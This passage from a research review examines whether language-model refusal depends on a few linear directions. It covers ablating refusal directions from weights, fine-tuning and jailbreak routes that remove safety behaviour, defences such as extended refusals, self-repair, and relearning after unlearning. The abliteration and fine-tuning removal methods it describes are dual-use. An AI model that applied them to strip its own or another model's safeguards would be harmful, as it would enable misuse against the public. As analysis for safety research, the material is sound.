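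They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay in the candidate subspace. The subspace held similar shares of the mathematical and harmful changes, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have held more of the harmful one. Keeping the part in this subspace also preserved more of the effect of training on both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in a random subspace.

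Next, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the change that lay in the subspace. The models became less harmful, but they also lost some of what they had learned about mathematics. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness by about as much as removing random ones did, and hurt mathematics more.

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different changes. Harmful training and alignment push behaviour in opposite ways, so if a safety subspace existed, the changes they cause should overlap strongly. In the aligned models, the change from harmful training instead overlapped most with the change from useful training. In models the team had trained specifically for safety, the safety change and the useful one overlapped most. They conclude that these directions serve learning in general.

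A similar test on activations compared the main directions of variation on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction. If two sets of activations share 99 of their 100 main directions, the measured overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction could still control refusal. The averages of two sets can also differ along a direction that isn't a main direction of variation in either.

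### The cost of deleting refusal from reasoning models

The small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured came from chat models that answer immediately. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models that write a chain of thought before answering. Three, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning that included training to reason about safety policies.

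They first tested whether the prompt alone determines if these models refuse, before any reasoning. For each prompt, a model generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined refusal, fixing the chain would not make the scores vary less. Fixing it reduced their average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in the distilled Llama, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

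The models also differed in how early the outcome became fixed. On prompts where the chain of thought was decisive, the distilled Llama's opening sentence often determined the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to consistently different outcomes. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The models differ in size as well as training, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

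Ablating a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than Yamaguchi and colleagues expected from earlier work on chat models. Directions computed from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought generally had low cosine similarity, so several directions probably contribute to refusal in these models too.

The edit also reduced capabilities more. The team tested the models on AIME 2025 mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms (a 30% fall would reduce a score of 50% to 35%).

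Some of the smaller falls could be noise, especially on AIME, where a few problems can change the score noticeably. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of the 12 would fall only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the 12 results are independent, but they aren't fully independent because they come from only four edited models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret the losses as partial entanglement between refusal and general abilities, but the choice of direction could also be a cause. For these tests, they computed the direction as the difference between averages over whole chains of thought that led to refusal and those that led to compliance. Much of a chain that leads to compliance is about working out the task, while one that leads to refusal may be more about rules and harm. The direction could therefore partly represent working through a problem,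 and deleting it could impair reasoning even if refusal itself were separate. Deleting random directions in the same models would help to show how much of the loss is specific to this one.

### Why the studies disagree about separability

The studies differ in what they edited or compared, and in how they looked for damage:

| Study | What it edited or compared | Models | Test of other abilities |
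|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One direction, deleted from activations or permanently from weights | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Knowledge questions and school mathematics |
| Wei and colleagues | Weights important for refusal but not for ordinary instructions | Llama 2 chat, 7 and 13 billion | Six tests with short answers |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Changes in weights during fine-tuning, and main directions of activations | Five Llama and Qwen models, about 1 to 7 billion | School mathematics |
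| Yamaguchi and colleagues | One direction, deleted from activations or permanently from weights | Four reasoning models, 7 to 20 billion | Competition mathematics, science and hard reasoning |

The two studies of weights mostly answer different questions. Suppose ten components of a model help it refuse, and eight of them also help with ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues would exclude the eight and report that two are specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues would look at the components that changed most in training, find mainly the shared eight, and report that safety is entangled with everything else. Both would be right, and the studies' results conflict only if the first is read as showing that all of safety sits in a small region, or the second as showing that no part of it is separate.

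The evidence doesn't fully support the second reading. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the main directions of particular changes and found none specific to safety, but a small direction that they didn't examine could still control refusal. There is direct evidence of such a direction in chat models' activations.

The conflicting results for chat and reasoning models are harder to reconcile, because the models, the directions and the tests all differed. Part of the explanation may be that small errors build up over a long solution, as they may have done in Borobia and colleagues' mathematics tests. The same damage would barely lower scores on a test with short answers. But this explanation is limited, because chat models' scores on school mathematics hardly changed, even though those problems also take several steps. Running the competition problems on chat models and their reasoning versions,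 with directions computed in the same way, would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model.

So far, refusal seems easy to separate in the chat models that researchers have studied most, but harder to separate in the few reasoning models they have tested. None of these experiments included a large proprietary model.

### Refusal and safety in the wider sense

Refusal and safety overlap but are not the same. A model that declines a request because it is incomplete prevents no harm. A model can behave safely without refusing, by correcting a false belief or helping with the harmless part of a request. Safety can also fail without any refusal, as when a model politely answers every question but misleads the user.

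A refusal direction is weak evidence about how models represent honesty or the avoidance of harm, because truth and sycophancy have their own directions, and even the harmfulness of a request is represented partly separately from refusal. If a model stayed honest after its refusal direction was deleted, that would be evidence against treating refusal as a stand-in for safety. Dishonesty after the deletion would be harder to interpret, because it could be a side effect of the edit.

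The size of those side effects depends on which direction is deleted. In Wollschläger and colleagues' seven models, deleting the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points, while deleting directions they had selected partly for having few side effects lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the score fell from 70.8% to 63.3% with the difference in means, but only to 67.9% with the selected direction. At least some of the original loss therefore came from other information in the difference in means, and a model can lose much of its refusal behaviour without losing as much accuracy as it did with that direction.

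TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, which is only one part of honesty. A model could score well on it and still deceive a user about its own actions. To extend the premise from refusal to safety in general, researchers would need to find directions that mediate honesty and harm avoidance when a model answers or acts, then test whether the same few directions control these behaviours across different kinds of task.

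## Does control by a single direction make a behaviour fragile?

The second premise of the argument is that a behaviour is fragile if a few linear directions mediate it. This is largely true by definition when the change is deleting a direction, because anyone who can delete a direction that most refusals depend on can remove those refusals. But the behaviour is fragile to that edit only if the model's other abilities survive it. A model can also lose a behaviour through changes that delete no direction.

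### Four ways to lose a behaviour

Deleting a direction requires access to a model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has. For a closed model, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who has stolen the model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, considers both cases realistic.

Further training can also remove refusal without removing the refusal direction. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, its internal representations of harm and refusal changed little. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples weakened the safety behaviour of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Whether training removes a behaviour depends on what the new examples reward, and can't be determined from the number of directions that mediate the behaviour.

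A third route is a jailbreak, an unusual prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Text can change the component along a refusal direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found inputs that strongly suppressed one such direction. But we can't tell from mediation alone how far text can move the component. Suppose a model refuses when the component is above 3, and a certain harmful request scores between 5 and 9 however the user words it. Ablation sets the component to 0 and the model complies, but rewording the request never gets it to comply. Another request might score 4 in plain English and 2 as a poem, so a user could get an answer by writing the request as a poem, without access to the model's internals.

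Finally, behaviour can drift in ordinary use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant persona. Across 15,000 user messages from long conversations, models tended to stay close to that persona when users asked for bounded tasks or technical explanations. They tended to move away from it when users asked them to reflect on their own processes or write in a character's voice, or when users disclosed emotional vulnerability. The direction makes this drift easy to measure, but a persona that depended on many directions could drift just as far.

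Linear mediation therefore gives a direct reason to expect a behaviour to be fragile to internal edits, but no direct reason to expect it to be fragile in other ways. The damage from deleting a direction also depends on how much that direction overlaps with others and how much of the signal lies outside it.

### Overlap and redundancy

Suppose a skill uses a signal of strength 10 along the direction (1, 0), and someone ablates the direction (0.7, 0.71). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7. The ablation subtracts the signal's component along the second direction, which is 7 × (0.7, 0.71), or about (4.9, 5), and leaves (5.1, −5). A later layer that reads along (1, 0) now gets 5.1 instead of 10, a loss of 49%.

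If two directions have a cosine of *c*, deleting one reduces the readout along the other by a fraction *c*². At a cosine of 0.1, the loss is only 1%. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so deleting one typically reduces the readout along the other by about 0.02%. This is why ablating a single random direction does so little. Removing a behaviour that depends on a single direction can still damage other skills if that direction overlaps heavily with the ones those skills use.

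Redundancy determines how much of the behaviour itself disappears. Suppose a model spreads a signal equally over *k* perpendicular directions, and later layers add up the parts. Deleting one of the directions then removes 1/*k* of the signal:

| Number of directions, *k* | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% |

The signal is equally linear in every row, and a probe could read it perfectly. If the model refuses whenever at least 60% of the usual signal remains, refusal can survive the loss of any one direction once three directions carry the signal.

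However, copying the same signal along several directions doesn't protect it from an attacker who chooses well which direction to delete. Suppose harmless requests are at (0, 0), and violent and fraudulent ones are both at (5, 5). Deleting the first entry leaves half of the signal, but the difference in means points along (5, 5), and ablating that direction moves every harmful request to (0, 0). This must happen because a rank-one edit can always make the averages of two classes equal.

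Suppose instead that violent requests are at (10, 0) and fraudulent ones at (0, 10). The difference in means is still (5, 5), but ablating it leaves violent requests at (5, −5) and fraudulent ones at (−5, 5). A model that refuses when the sum of the entries is above 3 would now comply with both, since the sums are 0, but one that refuses when *either* entry is above 3 would still refuse both. With *k* kinds of request arranged this way, ablation removes 1/*k* of each kind's own signal.

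So spreading refusal over more directions protects it against this attack only if different requests use different directions and later layers respond to each one separately. An attacker could also delete several directions at once, though this would be more likely to damage something else.

### Can training spread refusal out?

Labunets suggests that refusal concentrates along so few directions because developers often train models on refusals that start the same way, such as "I'm sorry". When a model learns to produce a given first word, training pushes its last activation towards the output vector for that word. If every refusal begins with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction.

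He measured this concentration with the *stable rank*. He subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful one, added up the squared lengths of the results, and divided this total by the part of it that lies along the strongest single direction. In the example above, the arrangement with both kinds of request at (5, 5) has a stable rank of 1, and the one with (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a stable rank of 2. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, sets of 60 harmful prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

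To test the explanation, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words across the refusals. He stopped each training run when the model refused about 60% of the questions, so that all versions started from a similar refusal rate. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means then removed fewer refusals.

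This is fairly good evidence that training data affects how concentrated refusal is, because the runs differed in little besides the wording of the refusals. But it comes from one model with a billion parameters and from refusals of harmless questions. He left attacks on several directions for later work and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed more than the opening. ("Abliteration" is a common name for permanently deleting a refusal direction from the weights.) They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests with extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. They added 5,711 ordinary exchanges to preserve the models' usefulness. The scores before and after ablation, in per cent except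 for perplexity, were:

| Model | Refusal | Coherent answers | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 to 20.7 | 100.0 to 100.0 | 47.5 to 46.8 | 14.1 to 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended | 100.0 to 92.7 | 100.0 to 89.1 | 46.4 to 41.8 | 16.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 to 15.1 | 100.0 to 100.0 | 65.6 to 64.0 | 21.6 to 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100.0 to 90.9 | 100.0 to 98.7 | 65.0 to 64.5 | 23.7 to 25.4 |
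| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 to 13.6 | 100.0 to 100.0 | 60.9 to 59.6 | 24.1 to 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100.0 to 96.7 | 100.0 to 96.2 | 59.6 to 54.4 | 26.7 to 49.5 |

The differences in refusal are far too large to be noise, but their cause is less certain. The original models had no additional refusal training, so some of the benefit may come from training on thousands of extra examples, regardless of their wording. Another possible cause is that an extended refusal starts with an overview, so the refusal may be determined only after the point where the attacker computed the direction. An automatic judge also scored refusal by whether an answer was safe, so a harmless overview or an incoherent answer could count as a refusal.

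Training designed to make models robust does not always spread refusal out. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. One had ordinary safety training. The others had further training under small disturbances chosen to make the model fail, either in the vectors for the input words or in the activations at the fourth layer. The team expected disturbances at the fourth layer to disperse refusal, but they concentrated it:

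| Training | Variation along the strongest direction | Along the strongest two | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | 54% | 20% |
| Disturbed input vectors | 44% | 49% | 38% |
| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 74% | 17% |

"Variation" here means the differences between the activations on harmful and harmless requests. The version with the least concentrated differences kept the most refusals, as we would expect from the redundancy calculation, but three versions of one model are too few to establish a trend. The gap between 17% and 20% could also be due to chance. In all three versions, ablating the direction from the version with a disturbed fourth layer was the most effective.

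Another approach is to make the direction hard to find. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited models' weights to replace the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins, and corrected later layers to preserve behaviour. After ablation, refusal was 2.2 points higher than without the defence in Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points higher in Gemma 2 9B. The gain in Gemma came with a greater loss of usefulness, and the rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same.

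Linear refusal can therefore be easy or hard to remove by ablating one direction, depending partly on how developers train the model.

### What counts as a clean removal?

After ablation, the extended-refusal versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost about five points on MMLU, while the originals lost about one. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become more intertwined with the models' general abilities. The result suggests a problem with how researchers judge whether an edit changes only the behaviour it targets.

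Removing grammar looks like general damage because most tests require grammar. Almost no tests require refusals, so removing refusal appears to leave other abilities intact. This difference makes refusal seem fragile and grammar robust, even if both edits remove their targets completely.

Part of the difference is that a model can comply instead of refusing, and developers have also trained it extensively to comply. Labunets found that the base version of OLMo 2 1B hardly refused, so ablating refusal in the chat version restores something like an earlier state that already worked. Ablating the distinction between nouns and verbs can't do the same, because a language model has no earlier state in which it writes well but can't tell them apart.

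Researchers could score refusal as a skill, using a test of 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests where the correct response is to refuse the harmful ones and help with the others. An unedited model might get 98 right. After ablation, it would help with everything and get 50 right, the same as guessing. By this measure, ablation destroys the model's ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

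The asymmetry applies to other behaviours too. Llama-3.3-70B wrote fluent answers when Jalal-Kamali suppressed its habit of asking for clarification, and a small Llama model lost most of its ability to choose correct translations without doing worse on other tasks. Whether or not a behaviour concerns safety, an edit appears to remove only its target when few tests depend on what it removes and the model has another behaviour to fall back on.

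A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that the asymmetry is the practical weakness of safety training. Someone who wants help with fraud benefits from removing a model's refusals but not from removing its grammar. Removing refusal is dangerous because it leaves the model's other abilities intact, whatever the reason.

This reply is right about the danger, at least for models whose weights are available. But under this explanation, refusal is fragile because it holds back abilities that the model keeps, not because a single direction controls it. Refusal would still be fragile if it depended on a thousand directions, as long as some easy method such as fine-tuning could remove it. The reply also gives no reason to think that capabilities would be hard to damage deliberately.

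Developers can perhaps make removing refusal less attractive. Ablating the refusal direction nearly doubled the perplexity of the extended-refusal version of Qwen2.5 1.5B and still left 97% of its refusals in place. However, the extended-refusal version of the 3B model lost less on MMLU after ablation than the original 3B model did, so extended refusals don't reliably make ablation more damaging.

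The same asymmetry makes it harder for a developer to delete a dangerous capability, because the deletion has to last and leave everything else intact.

### Do later layers repair the damage?

Deleting part of a model often changes its output less than the part's own contribution would suggest, because later parts compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters compensates when one layer is disrupted. The researchers gave the model 1,209 incomplete facts, such as which sport a named baseball player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's highest-scoring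 answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Some training methods switch off random parts of a network, which teaches it to work without them. This model wasn't trained that way, so its self-repair must have another cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads in several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but deleting it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes deleting a head improved the prediction.

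One cause of self-repair is that a model divides its final activation by a number proportional to the activation's length before choosing a word. Suppose the correct word's raw score is 8 and the length is 10, giving 0.8. Deleting a head that contributed 2 would reduce this to 0.6 if the length stayed the same. But if the length falls to 9, the score is 6/9, or 0.67, so a third of the loss is recovered without any backup parts. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They warn that self-repair may be largely a by-product of putting the model into a state that never occurs naturally.

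Another cause of self-repair is that some parts of a model constantly work against others. If an early part adds 1 to a score and a later part subtracts 0.7 in response, the net effect is 0.3. Deleting the early part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two such opposing heads account for 39% of self-repair in a GPT-2 Small task where the model has to copy a name.

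In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two neurons. When they replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, the models' preference for the right verdict fell by 53% to 57%.

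They then varied the strength of the signal in these main neurons, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the right verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = *own* + *γ*λ

Suppose *own* is 1 and *γ* is −2. The later neuron normally contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which pushes away from the right verdict. With λ at 0, it contributes +1, which pushes towards it. Only λ has changed, and *own* and *γ* are the same as before, so no new mechanism has switched on. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative *γ*.

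The straight lines also predicted measurements at intermediate strengths that the team had left out of the fit, which supports this account over one in which backups switch on suddenly. But the account may not cover all self-repair. The team selected neurons and directions that write words related to truth or falsity, and tested mainly true-or-false verdicts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), however, finds that self-repair is specific. Deleting the right three heads identified their backups with an AUROC of about 0.94, while deleting other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40.

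Ahmad and colleagues' main neurons affect a capability, judging whether a statement is true, and one neuron in Llama 3 8B had a very large influence on it. But replacing a signal with its opposite should do about twice as much damage as deleting it. If the effect is roughly linear, deletion would reduce these models' preference for the right verdict by about a quarter, which is much less than ablation reduces refusal in many chat models.

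Self-repair also complicates comparisons between refusal and skills. Researchers usually ablate a refusal direction at every layer, so later layers can't restore the signal along it. Later layers could still compensate for Han and colleagues' edits to neurons, as they can for most edits to attention heads. Skills may therefore look more robust than refusal partly because later layers could repair more of the damage. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer, so that later layers could not restore it linearly, the damage was severe. None of these self-repair studies compares how well models repair refusal with how well they repair a skill.

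Models can occasionally recover from steering partway through a response, too. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards unrelated topics while they answered practical questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by listing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised Llama's rate to 14.8%. Unsteered models also correct themselves after an off-topic beginning, so the restart seems to be largely a response to the off-topic text already written. This kind of recovery is too rare to undo most steering, and the experiment did not test refusal.

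### Does brief training bring it back?

Self-repair happens while a model runs. A stricter test of removal is to train the model a little and check whether the removed behaviour or knowledge returns. Most studies that use this test concern unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model.

Relearning is hard to interpret if the training examples contain the missing knowledge, because the model may learn it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts each, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups don't reveal the facts in the fifth, any improvement on the fifth must come from information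 still in the weights.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to give the correct text a lower probability, another disrupts its activations on the relevant topics, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on the fifth group back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for all three methods when the models' other abilities stayed largely intact, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

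Other studies mostly agree, but differ on what training is enough to restore unlearned knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning had reduced accuracy on the target facts to 0%, and retraining on 10% or 30% of those facts restored much of the accuracy on the rest. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the original performance. Even without training, rephrasing a question or giving five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

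However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fully restored unlearned knowledge with a few relevant examples but failed with irrelevant ones. These studies used different methods and data, and may define "unrelated" differently. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes relearning from harmless data to syntax. If so, examples on a different topic could still bring knowledge back when their sentences have a similar form.

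Better unlearning can slow the return of removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on models with equal accuracy before retraining. Retraining recovered less when the unlearning method had also changed minor components of the models' representations.

Deeb and Roger's test covers facts but not skills such as coding, because, they note, a skill cannot be divided into independent parts. Their results for knowledge still complicate the claim that capabilities are robust. Unlearning easily stops a model from using a fact in the ordinary way, so knowledge would count as fragile by the standard applied to refusal, but removing the fact from the weights is much harder.

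Lost safety behaviour also returns easily. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that ten safety examples reversed the harm from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 0%. A fixed opening phrase restored some safety behaviour without training. Because the phrase contains no safety knowledge, the paper concludes that the relevant representations had survived. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report full recovery from a single safety example in five models. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the weight changes that improve safety lie mostly along a few directions. If they are right, low dimensionality makes safety easier both to remove and to restore.

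The ten examples that restored refusal aren't directly comparable to the 628 facts Deeb and Roger used to restore knowledge, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice with a standard wording. A model can learn it quickly even if nothing is left of the original behaviour. Labunets taught a model to refuse a new topic with 40 questions. Rapid recovery of refusal is therefore weaker evidence of hidden information than the recovery of a date the model never saw in retraining. Fine-tuning had also removed these refusals, so their return doesn't show how easily refusal comes back after someone deletes a direction.

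Relearning speed is a poor measure even within one kind of knowledge. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited four parts of a small test model to remove a memorised secret, then trained each version on the secret itself. The secret came back after one to three training steps, but the unedited model also needed two steps by the same measure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model on the same 50 documents and claims only to rank unlearning methods, because more training would recover more knowledge whichever method was used.

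One of Deeb and Roger's results suggests a different reason safety training might be easy to undo. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and applied the same unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, retraining brought accuracy back to less than 35% of the original. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods had removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is more superficial than what it learns in its original training. Refusal also comes mostly from later training, so it could be easier to remove than older knowledge, however many directions it depends on. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one set of invented birthdays and the third method left most of them recoverable.
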